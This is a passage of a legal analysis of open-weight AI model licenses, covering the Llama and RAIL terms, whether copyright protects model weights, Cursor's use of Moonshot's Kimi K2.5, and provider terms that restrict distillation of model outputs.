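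The number of companies that would change their behavior probably depends on what they would have to replace. A television maker that gave up Linux would need another operating system and have to rewrite much of its own software. A small GPL library is easier to avoid, because there is often a similar one under a license that doesn't require publishing source code. DLA Piper (2026) already advises companies to check that their use of open-source software doesn't oblige them to disclose their own code. Many companies had policies requiring such checks long before the Conservancy sued Vizio, so a verdict for the Conservancy would be more likely to make existing policies stricter than to create new ones.

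## Licenses for open-weight models: Llama and the RAIL family

Copyright protects Linux developers' code, so they can sue a router maker that never read the GPL. Companies that release open-weight models have borrowed parts of the GPL in the hope of also binding recipients who never saw the license, but it is much less certain that copyright protects model weights.

The Llama and RAIL licenses are two examples of how developers of open-weight models try to bind downstream recipients. Meta wrote its own license for each generation of its Llama models. Researchers wrote the RAIL ("responsible AI license") family to carry bans on harmful use from one recipient to the next.

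### The Llama license

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge. They accept the agreement by clicking "I Accept" or "by using or distributing any portion or element of the Llama Materials." Under version 3 of the GPL, by contrast, anyone may run a program without accepting the license. Meta wants use to count as acceptance because the agreement's acceptable use policy restricts what people do with the model. For example, the Llama 4 policy, as copied in ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids generating fake reviews.

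Someone who downloads Llama from Meta and clicks "I Accept" has made a contract. Someone who gets it elsewhere without any notice probably has not, whatever the acceptance clause says. Meta therefore needs its terms to stay visible as the model moves. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, must:

- include a copy of the agreement with the model;
- display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation;
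- keep a copyright notice in a text file with every copy of the model; and
- begin the name of any model they distribute with "Llama" if they used Llama or its outputs to create or improve it.

Llama's naming requirements could help Meta in court, because a programmer who downloads a model called "Llama-Recipes" may have inquiry notice of Meta's terms even if the license file is missing.

Someone who gets a Llama model from another user has less secure permission to use it than they would under the GPL. The GPL automatically gives each recipient a license from the original developer. The Llama license has no such clause, and the rights it grants are "non-transferable". It is addressed to any "you" who uses the model, so each recipient seems to get a new license from Meta by accepting the agreement. A recipient who never received the agreement would have to argue that Meta's public offer covers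 them anyway.

The wording could also make it harder for Meta to claim infringement. The duties to pass on the agreement and display the name begin with "you shall", not "provided that". California law governs the agreement, and a court there might read these duties as covenants. A distributor who ignored them would then breach the contract but keep the license. Meta could terminate the license for any breach, and the distributor would have to delete the model and stop using it. Meta could more easily claim infringement over any copies the distributor made after termination.

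### People who receive Llama inside a product

Under Section 2 of the Llama license, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model has no license rights unless Meta chooses to grant them. Section 2 does not apply to anyone who receives Llama from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product."

This exemption matters only to companies with more than 700 million users. Without it, a company that large would need Meta's permission to use accounting software with Llama inside. The exemption covers only section 2, so on paper the acceptable use policy still applies to everyone who uses the model, including people who don't know it is in the product.

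Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* repeats the exemption. The accompanying policy also gives people who live in the EU and companies based there no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. End users of products that contain these models are again exempt. Meta explains in its FAQ that an EU resident employed by a company outside the EU may use the models for that job, but not for personal projects.

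A student in Lyon who copies Llama 4 from a website that deleted the license therefore has no permission from Meta and cannot get it by accepting the terms. Permission under the GPL does not depend on where a person lives.

### OpenRAIL and its flow-down clause

BigScience, a research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM in 2022. A FAQ published with BigScience's general-purpose license, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, says that people may freely reuse and redistribute the licensed model as long as the restrictions on use always apply, including to derivative works.

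A flow-down clause in the license is meant to achieve this. BigScience allows people to host, copy and distribute the model "provided that" they include its use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs the model or a derivative of it. The clause covers a company that runs the model on its own servers without giving customers a copy. A related license for models that write code, BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, also requires distributors to notify later users.

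BigScience's license for BLOOM lets distributors put different terms on their modified versions if they respect the flow-down clause, which requires them to pass on the use restrictions. The preamble to another variant, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *bigscience open rail m2*, sets the original use restrictions as the minimum. A later BigCode license also allows a "similar set of restrictions" that serves the same purpose, so after several rewrites the last user may be under somewhat different rules from the first.

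The RAIL licenses' "provided that" is better drafting than Llama's "you shall" because it makes passing on the restrictions a condition of the license. If copyright protects the weights, a distributor who leaves out the restrictions has probably broken that condition and infringed. But the user's duty to obey the restrictions comes mostly from a contract with the distributor. The GPL doesn't depend on such a contract because the developer licenses every recipient directly.

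Another weakness, which *Open RAIL M Unclear* (Mitchell, 2023) pointed out, is that the clause obliges a distributor to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and does not specify who should be able to. A distributor has little reason to sue a paying customer over a harmful use. The original developer might sue as a third-party beneficiary. That claim would be easier to argue than the Software Freedom Conservancy's claim against Vizio if the distributor's contract named the developer, but the clause does not require distributors to name anyone.

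### Meta drops its own license

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own computers. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the license as Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive software license. Anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the license text and existing notices, but the license has no acceptable use policy, user limit or naming requirement.

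Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed the model as open source. Amanda Brock, the head of the industry group OpenUK, called the terms a true open source license "without any commercial restrictions", but noted that Meta had released only the weights and not the training data or other components (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the license a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old."

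Saini describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. That is a plausible reason to drop unpopular terms, especially ones Meta might have struggled to enforce. In October, Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026) also presents as a response to Chinese competition. A license covers only the model it comes with, so developers who build on several Meta models have to check each model's license.

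### Does copyright protect weights?

If copyright does not protect weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and copying them in breach of a license condition is not copyright infringement. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that copyright probably does not protect weights in the United States.

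Their first reason is that American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office does not treat someone who prompts an image generator as the author of the picture, and compares the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think a model's developer is in a similar position. The developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers.

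Their second reason is that weights are functional, and Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection. McCabe, a former chief intellectual property lawyer at the technology company Genpact, takes the same view in *Shadow Derivatives* (2026). McCabe traces the rule to an 1879 Supreme Court case, which held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no control over the system itself. On this view, the exclusion deliberately leaves useful methods free for competitors, so courts should not treat it as a gap to fill.

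The best argument for copyright protection for model weights is that they resemble compiled software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, which looks more like pirating a program than borrowing a method from it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

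A developer could also argue that it selected its training data creatively. Judge White accepted a similar argument about the model railroad files in *Jacobsen*. But copying everything available on the internet involves little creative choice, and much of the later filtering is automatic. Even if the selection deserves protection, that copyright covers the dataset, and a model does not reproduce its dataset as a collection. The argument is strongest for a small fine-tuned model whose makers wrote every training example by hand, but a court might still find that the weights contain none of their writing.

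Henderson and Lemley also consider a developer who writes some text, trains the model to memorize it and then claims that every copy of the model contains the text. They doubt that a company would try this. The argument would be awkward for companies defending themselves against authors who claim that models contain copies of their books.

 

Henderson and Lemley seem to have the better case on weights alone, but a release usually contains more than weights. The "Llama Materials" that Meta licenses also include program code and documentation, which copyright protects because people wrote them. A website that reposts the whole package needs permission for those parts. However, Henderson and Lemley note that a programmer who has the weights can usually rewrite the software needed to run them.

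Recent rulings about model weights have mostly concerned whether a model copies the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights.

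### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU copyright law requires a work to reflect its author's own creative choices, so the objection about authorship applies there too. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar problems in EU and Canadian law.

The UK has an unusual rule for computer-generated works with no human author. It treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author, and that could include a company that trains a model. A court would still have to decide that weights are original and are a type of work that copyright covers. The government consulted in 2024 on abolishing the rule.

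The EU also gives the maker of a database a separate right, which binds strangers just as copyright does. The maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. Model weights fit the requirements poorly. A database is a collection of independent items that people can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The Court of Justice of the EU has also refused to count investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting it, and training creates the weights. The right generally belongs only to makers based in the EU, which is a further obstacle for American and Chinese developers. The UK has a similar right for its own makers.

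### What a contract can still do

Without copyright, the license on an open-weight model binds only people who agreed to it, as with the telephone listings in *ProCD*.

Even someone who agreed to the terms might argue that copyright law preempts the contract. American courts disagree on this. Courts that follow *ProCD* usually enforce such contracts, while the federal appeals court in New York has rejected a contract claim over the copying of song lyrics that the plaintiff did not own. Henderson and Lemley think that terms about copying, naming or competing models are the most likely to be preempted, because they come closest to recreating a copyright. They expect bans on harmful use to be less vulnerable, because a rule against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than control over copies.

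Some license terms are therefore easier to enforce through copyright, and others through contract. Under *MDY*, a ban on harmful use is hard to enforce through copyright, but it may be among the safest terms to enforce through a contract. However, the people most likely to misuse a model may never have entered into a contract.

### A chain of four, if copyright protects the weights

Suppose a lab releases a language model under the same license terms as Llama. A fine-tuner clicks "I Accept" and trains the model further on hotel descriptions. The fine-tuner then removes the lab's agreement and notices, labels the result with the permissive MIT license, and posts it under a new name on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. An app maker builds the model into a phone app and sells 20,000 copies. A hotel manager buys the app and uses it to write fake reviews. All four are in the United States.

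The lab needs nobody's license for its own weights, although owners of the training data may have claims against it.

The fine-tuner has broken a contract. Whether they have also infringed depends on whether a court reads the duty to pass on the agreement as a condition. If the duty is only a covenant, the lab should terminate the license before suing over any further copies.

The app maker made no promise to the lab, but it copied the weights 20,000 times. The MIT label is no defense, because the fine-tuner had no power to license the lab's rights. The app maker could argue that the lab's public license covered it all along, but it would then have to accept that license's terms. It could comply from now on more easily than the router shop could, because it can find the agreement online and add the missing notices in an afternoon.

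The hotel manager never saw the lab's terms and so did not agree to the ban on fake reviews. Writing the reviews does not infringe copyright. Running the app copies the weights into the phone's memory. Under *Vernor*, that copying can infringe if the person neither owns their copy nor has a license, but the lab would gain little by suing over it.

### The same chain without copyright

If copyright does not protect the weights, the lab cannot sue anyone for copying them.

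The lab still has a contract claim against the fine-tuner, but it would struggle to prove a loss because the model was free and, unlike Artifex, the lab sells no commercial license whose price could measure the damages. A court might order the fine-tuner to restore the agreement and notices, unless it held that copyright law preempts the contract claim.

The app maker owes the lab nothing for the weights, even if the lab sends it a letter. It can reject the license and keep selling the app, unlike the printer company that copied Ghostscript.

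The hotel manager owes the lab nothing either, but federal rules against fake reviews apply whatever the license contains.

An OpenRAIL license would not have helped the lab here. The app maker would have been bound only if the fine-tuner had put the restrictions into a contract with it, which the fine-tuner did not do. Without copyright, once one person drops the terms, they no longer bind later recipients.

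### How often the terms get lost

Fine-tuners often change the license. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to compare the license labels of original models and their derivatives. The label changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 such pairs. Most changes were from restrictive terms, such as those for Llama, Google's Gemma and the RAIL models, to permissive or copyleft licenses. Gemma's license requires distributors to give recipients a copy, but when derivatives changed the Gemma label, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT.

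Putting a new license label on a derived model is not necessarily a breach, since the OpenRAIL licenses let people choose their own terms if they keep the use restrictions. But a person who sees only "MIT" has little reason to look for restrictions. The original model's description was also, on average, about twice as long as the derived model's.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for 9,112 popular models in applications on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They checked that each program loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, then compared the licenses using a set of compatibility rules. They found license conflicts in 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between a model and a code repository. Only 0.4 percent of the repositories that used a model with an AI-specific license had a license of that type themselves.

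These figures probably exaggerate how often people break the terms. Many programs contain only the name of a model and download it from Hugging Face when they run. A programmer who puts an MIT license on such a program is licensing their own code and may not be distributing the model. The figures also depend heavily on the rules used to identify conflicts. Under two other sets of rules, which took less account of AI-specific licenses, conflicts appeared in only 1.1 and 3.2 percent of links.

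Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, studied 12,180 repositories, 3,988 models and 708 datasets, and found at least one conflict in 52 percent of supply chains. They counted some missing licenses and some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts, though programmers combine those two licenses all the time. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of writing. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses.

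Permissive licenses also get lost. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, checking for license files and copyright notices as well as labels. Among 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive license), 95.8 percent lacked the full license text, and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Even when a model had both, the application kept the model's notice in only 5.75 percent of 2,104 model-to-application links.

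Prominent organizations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of them, seven had both the license text and the notice. The researchers searched only files with likely names, but their checks suggested that this found about 94 percent of the relevant material, so the limited search does not explain the low count.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that using such a model may fall outside the license and therefore infringe. That seems too pessimistic when the owner chose the label. A company that publishes a model as "MIT" has told everyone they may use it, and it can hardly sue them for leaving out a notice it never wrote. The risk is greater when someone other than the owner added the label, as the fine-tuner did in the chain above. A missing license file makes it harder to tell which of these happened.

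### California's AI Transparency Act

A legislature can put a duty on downstream parties directly, whether or not copyright protects the weights. California's AI Transparency Act partly does this. It requires large providers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio to embed hidden information in the output so that people can trace its origin.

Under the licensing provisions Henderson and Lemley quote, a provider that licenses its system must "require by contract" that the licensee keep the system able to add this information. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

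The last of these duties comes from the statute, so a licensee cannot escape it by arguing that copyright does not protect weights or that copyright law preempts the contract. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue to enforce it. The legislature passed the Act in 2024 to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a 2025 amendment delayed it until August 2, 2026.

The Act still depends on the provider knowing its licensees. A company that offers a model for anyone to download may never learn who altered it. The provisions that Henderson and Lemley quote also do not require a licensee to impose the same duty on the next recipient. If the fine-tuner in the chain above had disabled the hidden information in an image generator, it is doubtful that the app maker would count as a licensee whose license the provider could revoke. A plain Apache 2.0 license makes this problem worse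 because it does not require anyone to preserve the information, and its copyright grant is irrevocable.

The 2025 amendment partly deals with this by regulating websites that offer AI models for download. From January 1, 2027, these websites must not knowingly provide a system that fails to add the required information. This duty does not depend on a license, so it applies even if a website never agreed to the developer's terms.

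Henderson and Lemley go further and argue that statutes, rather than private terms, should define and restrict harmful uses of AI. Public authorities can already act against some of these uses. In 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city relied on California's unfair competition law, so it did not have to prove that anyone had accepted a model license.

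## A model passed through an intermediary: Kimi K2.5 and Cursor

A company that builds on an open-weight model can get separate permission from the developer, or from an intermediary the developer has authorized to grant it, instead of relying on the published license. A dispute in March 2026 over the coding tool Cursor was largely about whether Cursor had such permission.

On March 19 Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. In the launch post, Cursor called it "frontier-level" but did not name the model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

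A developer known as Fynn found the name within hours by routing Cursor's internet traffic through a program that recorded each request, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

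Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection the same day. Robinson said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

### Moonshot's two answers

Several Moonshot employees wrote on X that Cursor had not asked them for a license, according to deepakness's *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. One of them, Yulun Du, pointed out that Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 split text into units identically, and complained that Cursor had neither respected the license nor paid any fees (VibecodedThis, *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*). The employees then deleted their posts.

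Cursor said it complied with the license through the terms of its partner Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. In a March 20 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

In deepakness's view, this was a misunderstanding because Moonshot's employees had not known about the arrangement with Fireworks. Others speculated that Cursor had paid for a license after the posts went viral. The first explanation is plausible, since people who train models may not know what their company's sales contracts allow. Which explanation is correct matters less now than it did on launch day, because a copyright owner can approve a use afterwards and give up any claim over earlier use.

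### A duty triggered by use

Moonshot calls the license on its K2 models a "Modified MIT License". The license for the first K2 model, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, starts with the standard MIT text. Anyone who obtains a copy may use, modify, sell and sublicense the model, as long as they include the copyright notice and the license with every copy.

Moonshot added one sentence to the end of the license. It requires a company to "prominently display" the model's name in a product's interface if the model or a derivative "is used for any of your commercial products or services" and the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The name would have been "Kimi K2.5" for Composer 2.

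The clause applies when a company uses the model in a product, even if the company never distributes the model. Composer 2 runs on servers, and customers never receive a copy of it. The ordinary GPL would require nothing of a company that ran a modified program this way. The Affero GPL would require the company to provide the source code, while Moonshot's clause requires only that the product display the model's name.

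Cursor was valued at $29.3 billion, so it very probably exceeded the revenue threshold. The clause appears to count all of the product's revenue, however little of it comes from Kimi. The clause does not define "prominently".

### What Fireworks had to pass on

Like Artifex and Entr'Ouvert, Moonshot can offer anyone a private license alongside its public one. A company whose private license covers everything it does with the model doesn't need the public one, and has to name the model only if the private license also requires it.

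Moonshot could have extended such a permission to Cursor by allowing Fireworks to grant sublicenses, by licensing Fireworks' customers directly, or by promising not to enforce the naming clause against them. A sublicense is the least secure of these for Cursor, because it may end if Moonshot cancels Fireworks' rights.

The permission also had to be broad, because Cursor modified the model as well as sending it questions through Fireworks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes training Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of code and then applying reinforcement learning. Cursor trained the model on a cluster separate from Fireworks' servers. After each step of reinforcement learning, it uploaded the changes in the weights to shared storage. Fireworks' servers in the United States and Europe then downloaded the changes, rebuilt the modified model and ran it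 on practice tasks.

Cursor therefore needed permission to copy the weights to its training cluster, modify them, have Fireworks copy the result, and sell access to it without showing Kimi's name. A contract that only let Fireworks' customers query the original model would not have been enough. The public license allows copying and modification, but Cursor could not rely on that permission while ignoring the license's naming clause. Either the private grant covered all four acts, or Moonshot waived the naming clause.

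Fireworks could not have waived it on its own. The public license lets Fireworks sublicense the model, but not on better terms than Fireworks itself received. Without authority from Moonshot, an assurance from Fireworks would have protected Cursor no more than the manufacturer's assurance protected Fantec. Cursor is in a better position than Fantec because Moonshot, which owns the model, publicly confirmed the arrangement.

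### Contracts nobody else can read

Neither Moonshot's agreement with Fireworks nor Fireworks' agreement with Cursor is public. Fireworks AI's published account of its work on Composer 2 covers speed, cost and the transfer of weights between clusters, but not license terms. Moonshot's post mentions access through Fireworks' platform, but does not give the date of the authorization or say whether it covers weights that Cursor modified elsewhere. The post also does not mention the naming clause.

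VentureBeat concluded that Cursor's use was commercially licensed, but that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement. Both can be true only if the authorization came late or did not waive that requirement.

The post is probably enough to protect Cursor. A court would be unlikely to let Moonshot sue over a use that Moonshot had publicly called authorized, at least for the period before any withdrawal of that approval. Another Fireworks customer could not rely on the post in the same way, because it names only Cursor. That customer should ask to see the term that lets Fireworks pass on permission, or get written confirmation from Moonshot.

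On April 29 two House committees requested Cursor's communications with Chinese model providers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In their joint report of November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two of the companies the committees studied, Airbnb and DoorDash, had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Such companies can rely only on the models' public licenses, unless a host has obtained better terms for them.

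### Suppose there had been no deal

No court has ruled on the episode, and Moonshot does not appear to have sued. If Moonshot had made no agreement with Fireworks, Cursor would have had to defend itself under the public license.

If copyright protects weights, which is doubtful, hosting a modified model needs permission even though no customer receives a copy. Cursor adapted the model, and both Cursor and Fireworks copied the weights onto several sets of machines. The American exception for copies needed to run a program would be hard to apply to a company that retrains a model and sells access to it from clusters on two continents.

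The public license gives the necessary permission, so Moonshot could claim infringement only if the naming clause is a condition of that permission. The standard MIT text grants permission "subject to the following conditions" and then requires users to keep the notices. Moonshot's clause comes later, after the disclaimer of warranties, and uses the words "you shall".

Moonshot could answer that the clause should have the same force as the rest of the license, because it described the clause as a modification of the license. It could also cite *Jacobsen*, which concerned a duty to give credit, but the license in that case used the words "provided that". Under *MDY*, the clause would also need a connection to one of the owner's exclusive rights. That connection is weaker for a rule about the interface of a high-earning product than for a rule about what must accompany each copy. The clause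 therefore looks more like a covenant than a condition.

Moonshot would then have to prove that Cursor had agreed to the license. Cursor would struggle to claim that it didn't know the terms. Its researchers compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, before choosing it, and a business that builds its main model on someone else's would be expected to read the license. If Moonshot normally charges for permission to leave out the name, it could use the price of a commercial license as evidence of damages, as Artifex did.

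Fireworks could be liable for copyright infringement only if the clause was a condition of the license. In that case, ignorance would be no defense, because its servers copied the modified weights. Fireworks could argue that Cursor made those copies by using an automated service, but it would have a harder time making that argument than an internet provider that merely carries data.

### What Cursor's users owe

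A programmer who uses Composer sends instructions and code to a server and gets code back. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, the current version, Composer 2.5, is available only in Cursor. The programmer never copies, modifies or distributes the weights, so they need no copyright permission from Moonshot. They also made no promise to Moonshot, even if they have read about Kimi in the news.

On the same page, an engineering manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase recommends Composer 2.5. Coinbase does not have to put "Kimi K2.5" in its app, even if its programmers write part of the app with Composer. Taken literally, the naming clause might seem to require it, because Coinbase would be using a derivative of Kimi "for" a commercial product. But the license is addressed to people who obtain a copy of the model, and Coinbase has not obtained one.

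A dispute further up the chain could still harm users. If a court ordered Cursor to stop running the model, users would lose access to it, and any claim they had would be against Cursor under their contracts with the company.

### Composer 2.5 and the Kimi K3 license

Cursor has been open about the base model since March, when its technical report named Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5, released on May 18, is built on the same version of Kimi, with 85 percent of the computing spent on Cursor's own training (Handy AI (2026), in *Model Drop*). Cursor's page about the model also names Kimi.

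This disclosure addresses the complaint about secrecy, but it may not satisfy the license. The clause requires the name to appear in the product's interface, and Handy AI notes that Cursor's model menu lists "cursor-composer-2-5" instead. Unless the name appears prominently elsewhere in the product, Cursor still needs private permission to omit it.

Moonshot rewrote its terms when it released the weights of Kimi K3 in July. The license, printed in full in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, is no longer labeled a modified MIT license. It keeps the naming duty and the thresholds for products, but now lists the duty among the numbered conditions of the permission. This strengthens Moonshot's argument that a company omitting the name has infringed, although the company could still raise the objection from *MDY*.

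The K3 license also has a new rule for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The rule does not cover a product that only builds the model into particular features, so a coding tool like Cursor would probably fall outside it. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release.

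Neither the naming duty nor the rule for hosts applies to "use of the Software accessed through" Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners." The public license therefore gives a company that uses K3 through a certified host what Cursor had to get from private contracts. The company still has to find out whether its host is certified, and the license gives no instructions for checking. It is also unclear whether a company "accesses" the model through a partner if, like Cursor, it changes the weights on a separate cluster and has the partner run the modified model.

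Moonshot announced another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and promised to release its weights under an open license on November 4 (Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). None of these later licenses changes the terms on Kimi K2.5.

Cursor may not need Moonshot's permission for much longer. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor and SpaceX are training a much larger model from scratch. Until Cursor retires Composer 2.5, the sale may also raise the question of whether the private grant survives a change of ownership, since commercial licenses often restrict transfers or let the licensor cancel when the licensee is sold.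 Moonshot's public license is open to anyone who obtains a copy, regardless of who owns the company.

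## Terms on model outputs: distillation and third parties

Moonshot attaches its terms to weights that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the outputs, so they use their terms to try to control what customers do with those outputs.

Model providers most want to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A developer who does this pays for each difficult answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

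### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual customers, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to extract output automatically. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also ban using output to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

Anthropic's and Google's terms focus on use of the service. In the 2024 and 2025 versions that Henderson and Lemley quote, Anthropic barred customers from using its services to develop competing products or train AI models, and Google barred them from using Gemini to develop competing models. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that Anthropic still restricts training competing systems without its permission.

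Meta's license for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta has allowed this but requires the new model's name to begin with "Llama". If a lab distills Llama 3.1 into a model called Heron and distributes it, only the name breaks the license.

The companies restrict the outputs but generally do not claim to own them. Under OpenAI's terms, as between the company and the customer, the customer owns the output, and OpenAI assigns the customer "all our right, title, and interest, if any". OpenAI probably has nothing to assign, because American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that requirement in 2025 in a case about a machine-made picture. A customer who rewrites an answer may own the copyright in the changes, and a songwriter keeps the copyright in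 any lyrics that appear in the output. The British rule on computer-generated works might give someone copyright in an ordinary answer, but it is unclear whether that would be the developer or the customer.

### A million answers

Suppose Nadia, a math tutor in Chicago, uses her personal ChatGPT account to run a script that submits a million algebra questions and saves the answers. She posts the collection on Hugging Face under the MIT license without mentioning OpenAI's terms. A startup in Denver downloads it and uses it to train a tutoring model that competes with ChatGPT.

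Nadia accepted the terms when she signed up, and she broke them by extracting answers automatically. Whether she also broke the ban on competing models is less clear, since she did not build one. OpenAI could argue that collecting training data is part of developing a model, but its terms do not generally forbid customers from publishing answers. If she had paid for OpenAI's API, a service that lets programs send requests, running a script might not have broken the terms.

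OpenAI can close Nadia's account, but it would struggle to get much more. To win damages, it would have to prove what the breach cost, which Henderson and Lemley expect to be hard to calculate. Under the consumer terms, a claim for damages would normally go to private arbitration, which creates no precedent. OpenAI could ask a court to order Nadia to stop, but the order would not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

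The startup made no promise to OpenAI, and knowing about the restriction would not make it a party to the contract. Macy's was in the same position when it sold the discounted novels.

The startup's position is slightly weaker if it has its own ChatGPT account. But OpenAI defines "Output" as what a customer receives in response to that customer's own input, and its terms refer separately to "other users' output". On this reading, the ban does not stop one customer from training on answers another customer obtained. Microsoft's Copilot terms, as Henderson and Lemley quote them, are broader because they cover any "data from the AI services".

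*Meta v. Bright Data*, a California case, suggests that courts will not extend such terms beyond their wording. Bright Data, which collects and sells data from websites, had Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sued it for breaking both sites' terms. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim because the terms did not forbid collecting public data while logged out, and Meta had not shown that Bright Data collected data while logged in. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month. The judge relied on the wording of the terms, not on preemption, so a company could try to avoid the same result by writing broader terms.

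### Nothing to withhold

The GPL binds people who never saw it only because they need permission to copy the program. If nobody owns copyright in Nadia's answers, the startup needs no permission to copy them. It could then ignore OpenAI's restrictions, even if each were written as a condition beginning with "provided that".

OpenAI has assigned Nadia its share of any copyright in the answers, so she is the one who could attach conditions, at least to the questions she wrote herself. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that users can therefore publish outputs under the MIT or Apache license and that OpenAI's restrictions do not follow the data. This is right about people who receive the data from someone else. But a license adds little if the answers have no copyright, and releasing them under the MIT license does not free Nadia from her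 own promises to OpenAI.

Companies whose material has human authors are in a stronger position. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup over content from the legal database Westlaw. Lawyers employed by Westlaw's owner wrote the disputed summaries, so the owner could sue for infringement without relying on a promise by the startup.

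Henderson and Lemley conclude that terms of service do not "run with" a model's output to bind later recipients. Some courts have enforced restrictions that travel with a piece of software, but those restrictions were attached to a particular thing. OpenAI disclaims ownership of the text and does not attach a contract to it that passes to the next reader. There is also probably no physical or intellectual property to which it could attach one. OpenAI forbids customers to assign their rights under the terms, but that clause also binds only the customer.

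### Interference, secrets and computer access

OpenAI could try claims that do not depend on a promise by the startup. The most promising is interference with contract, which makes it wrongful to induce someone else to break a promise. In California the plaintiff must prove that:

- it had a valid contract with someone;
- the defendant knew about the contract;
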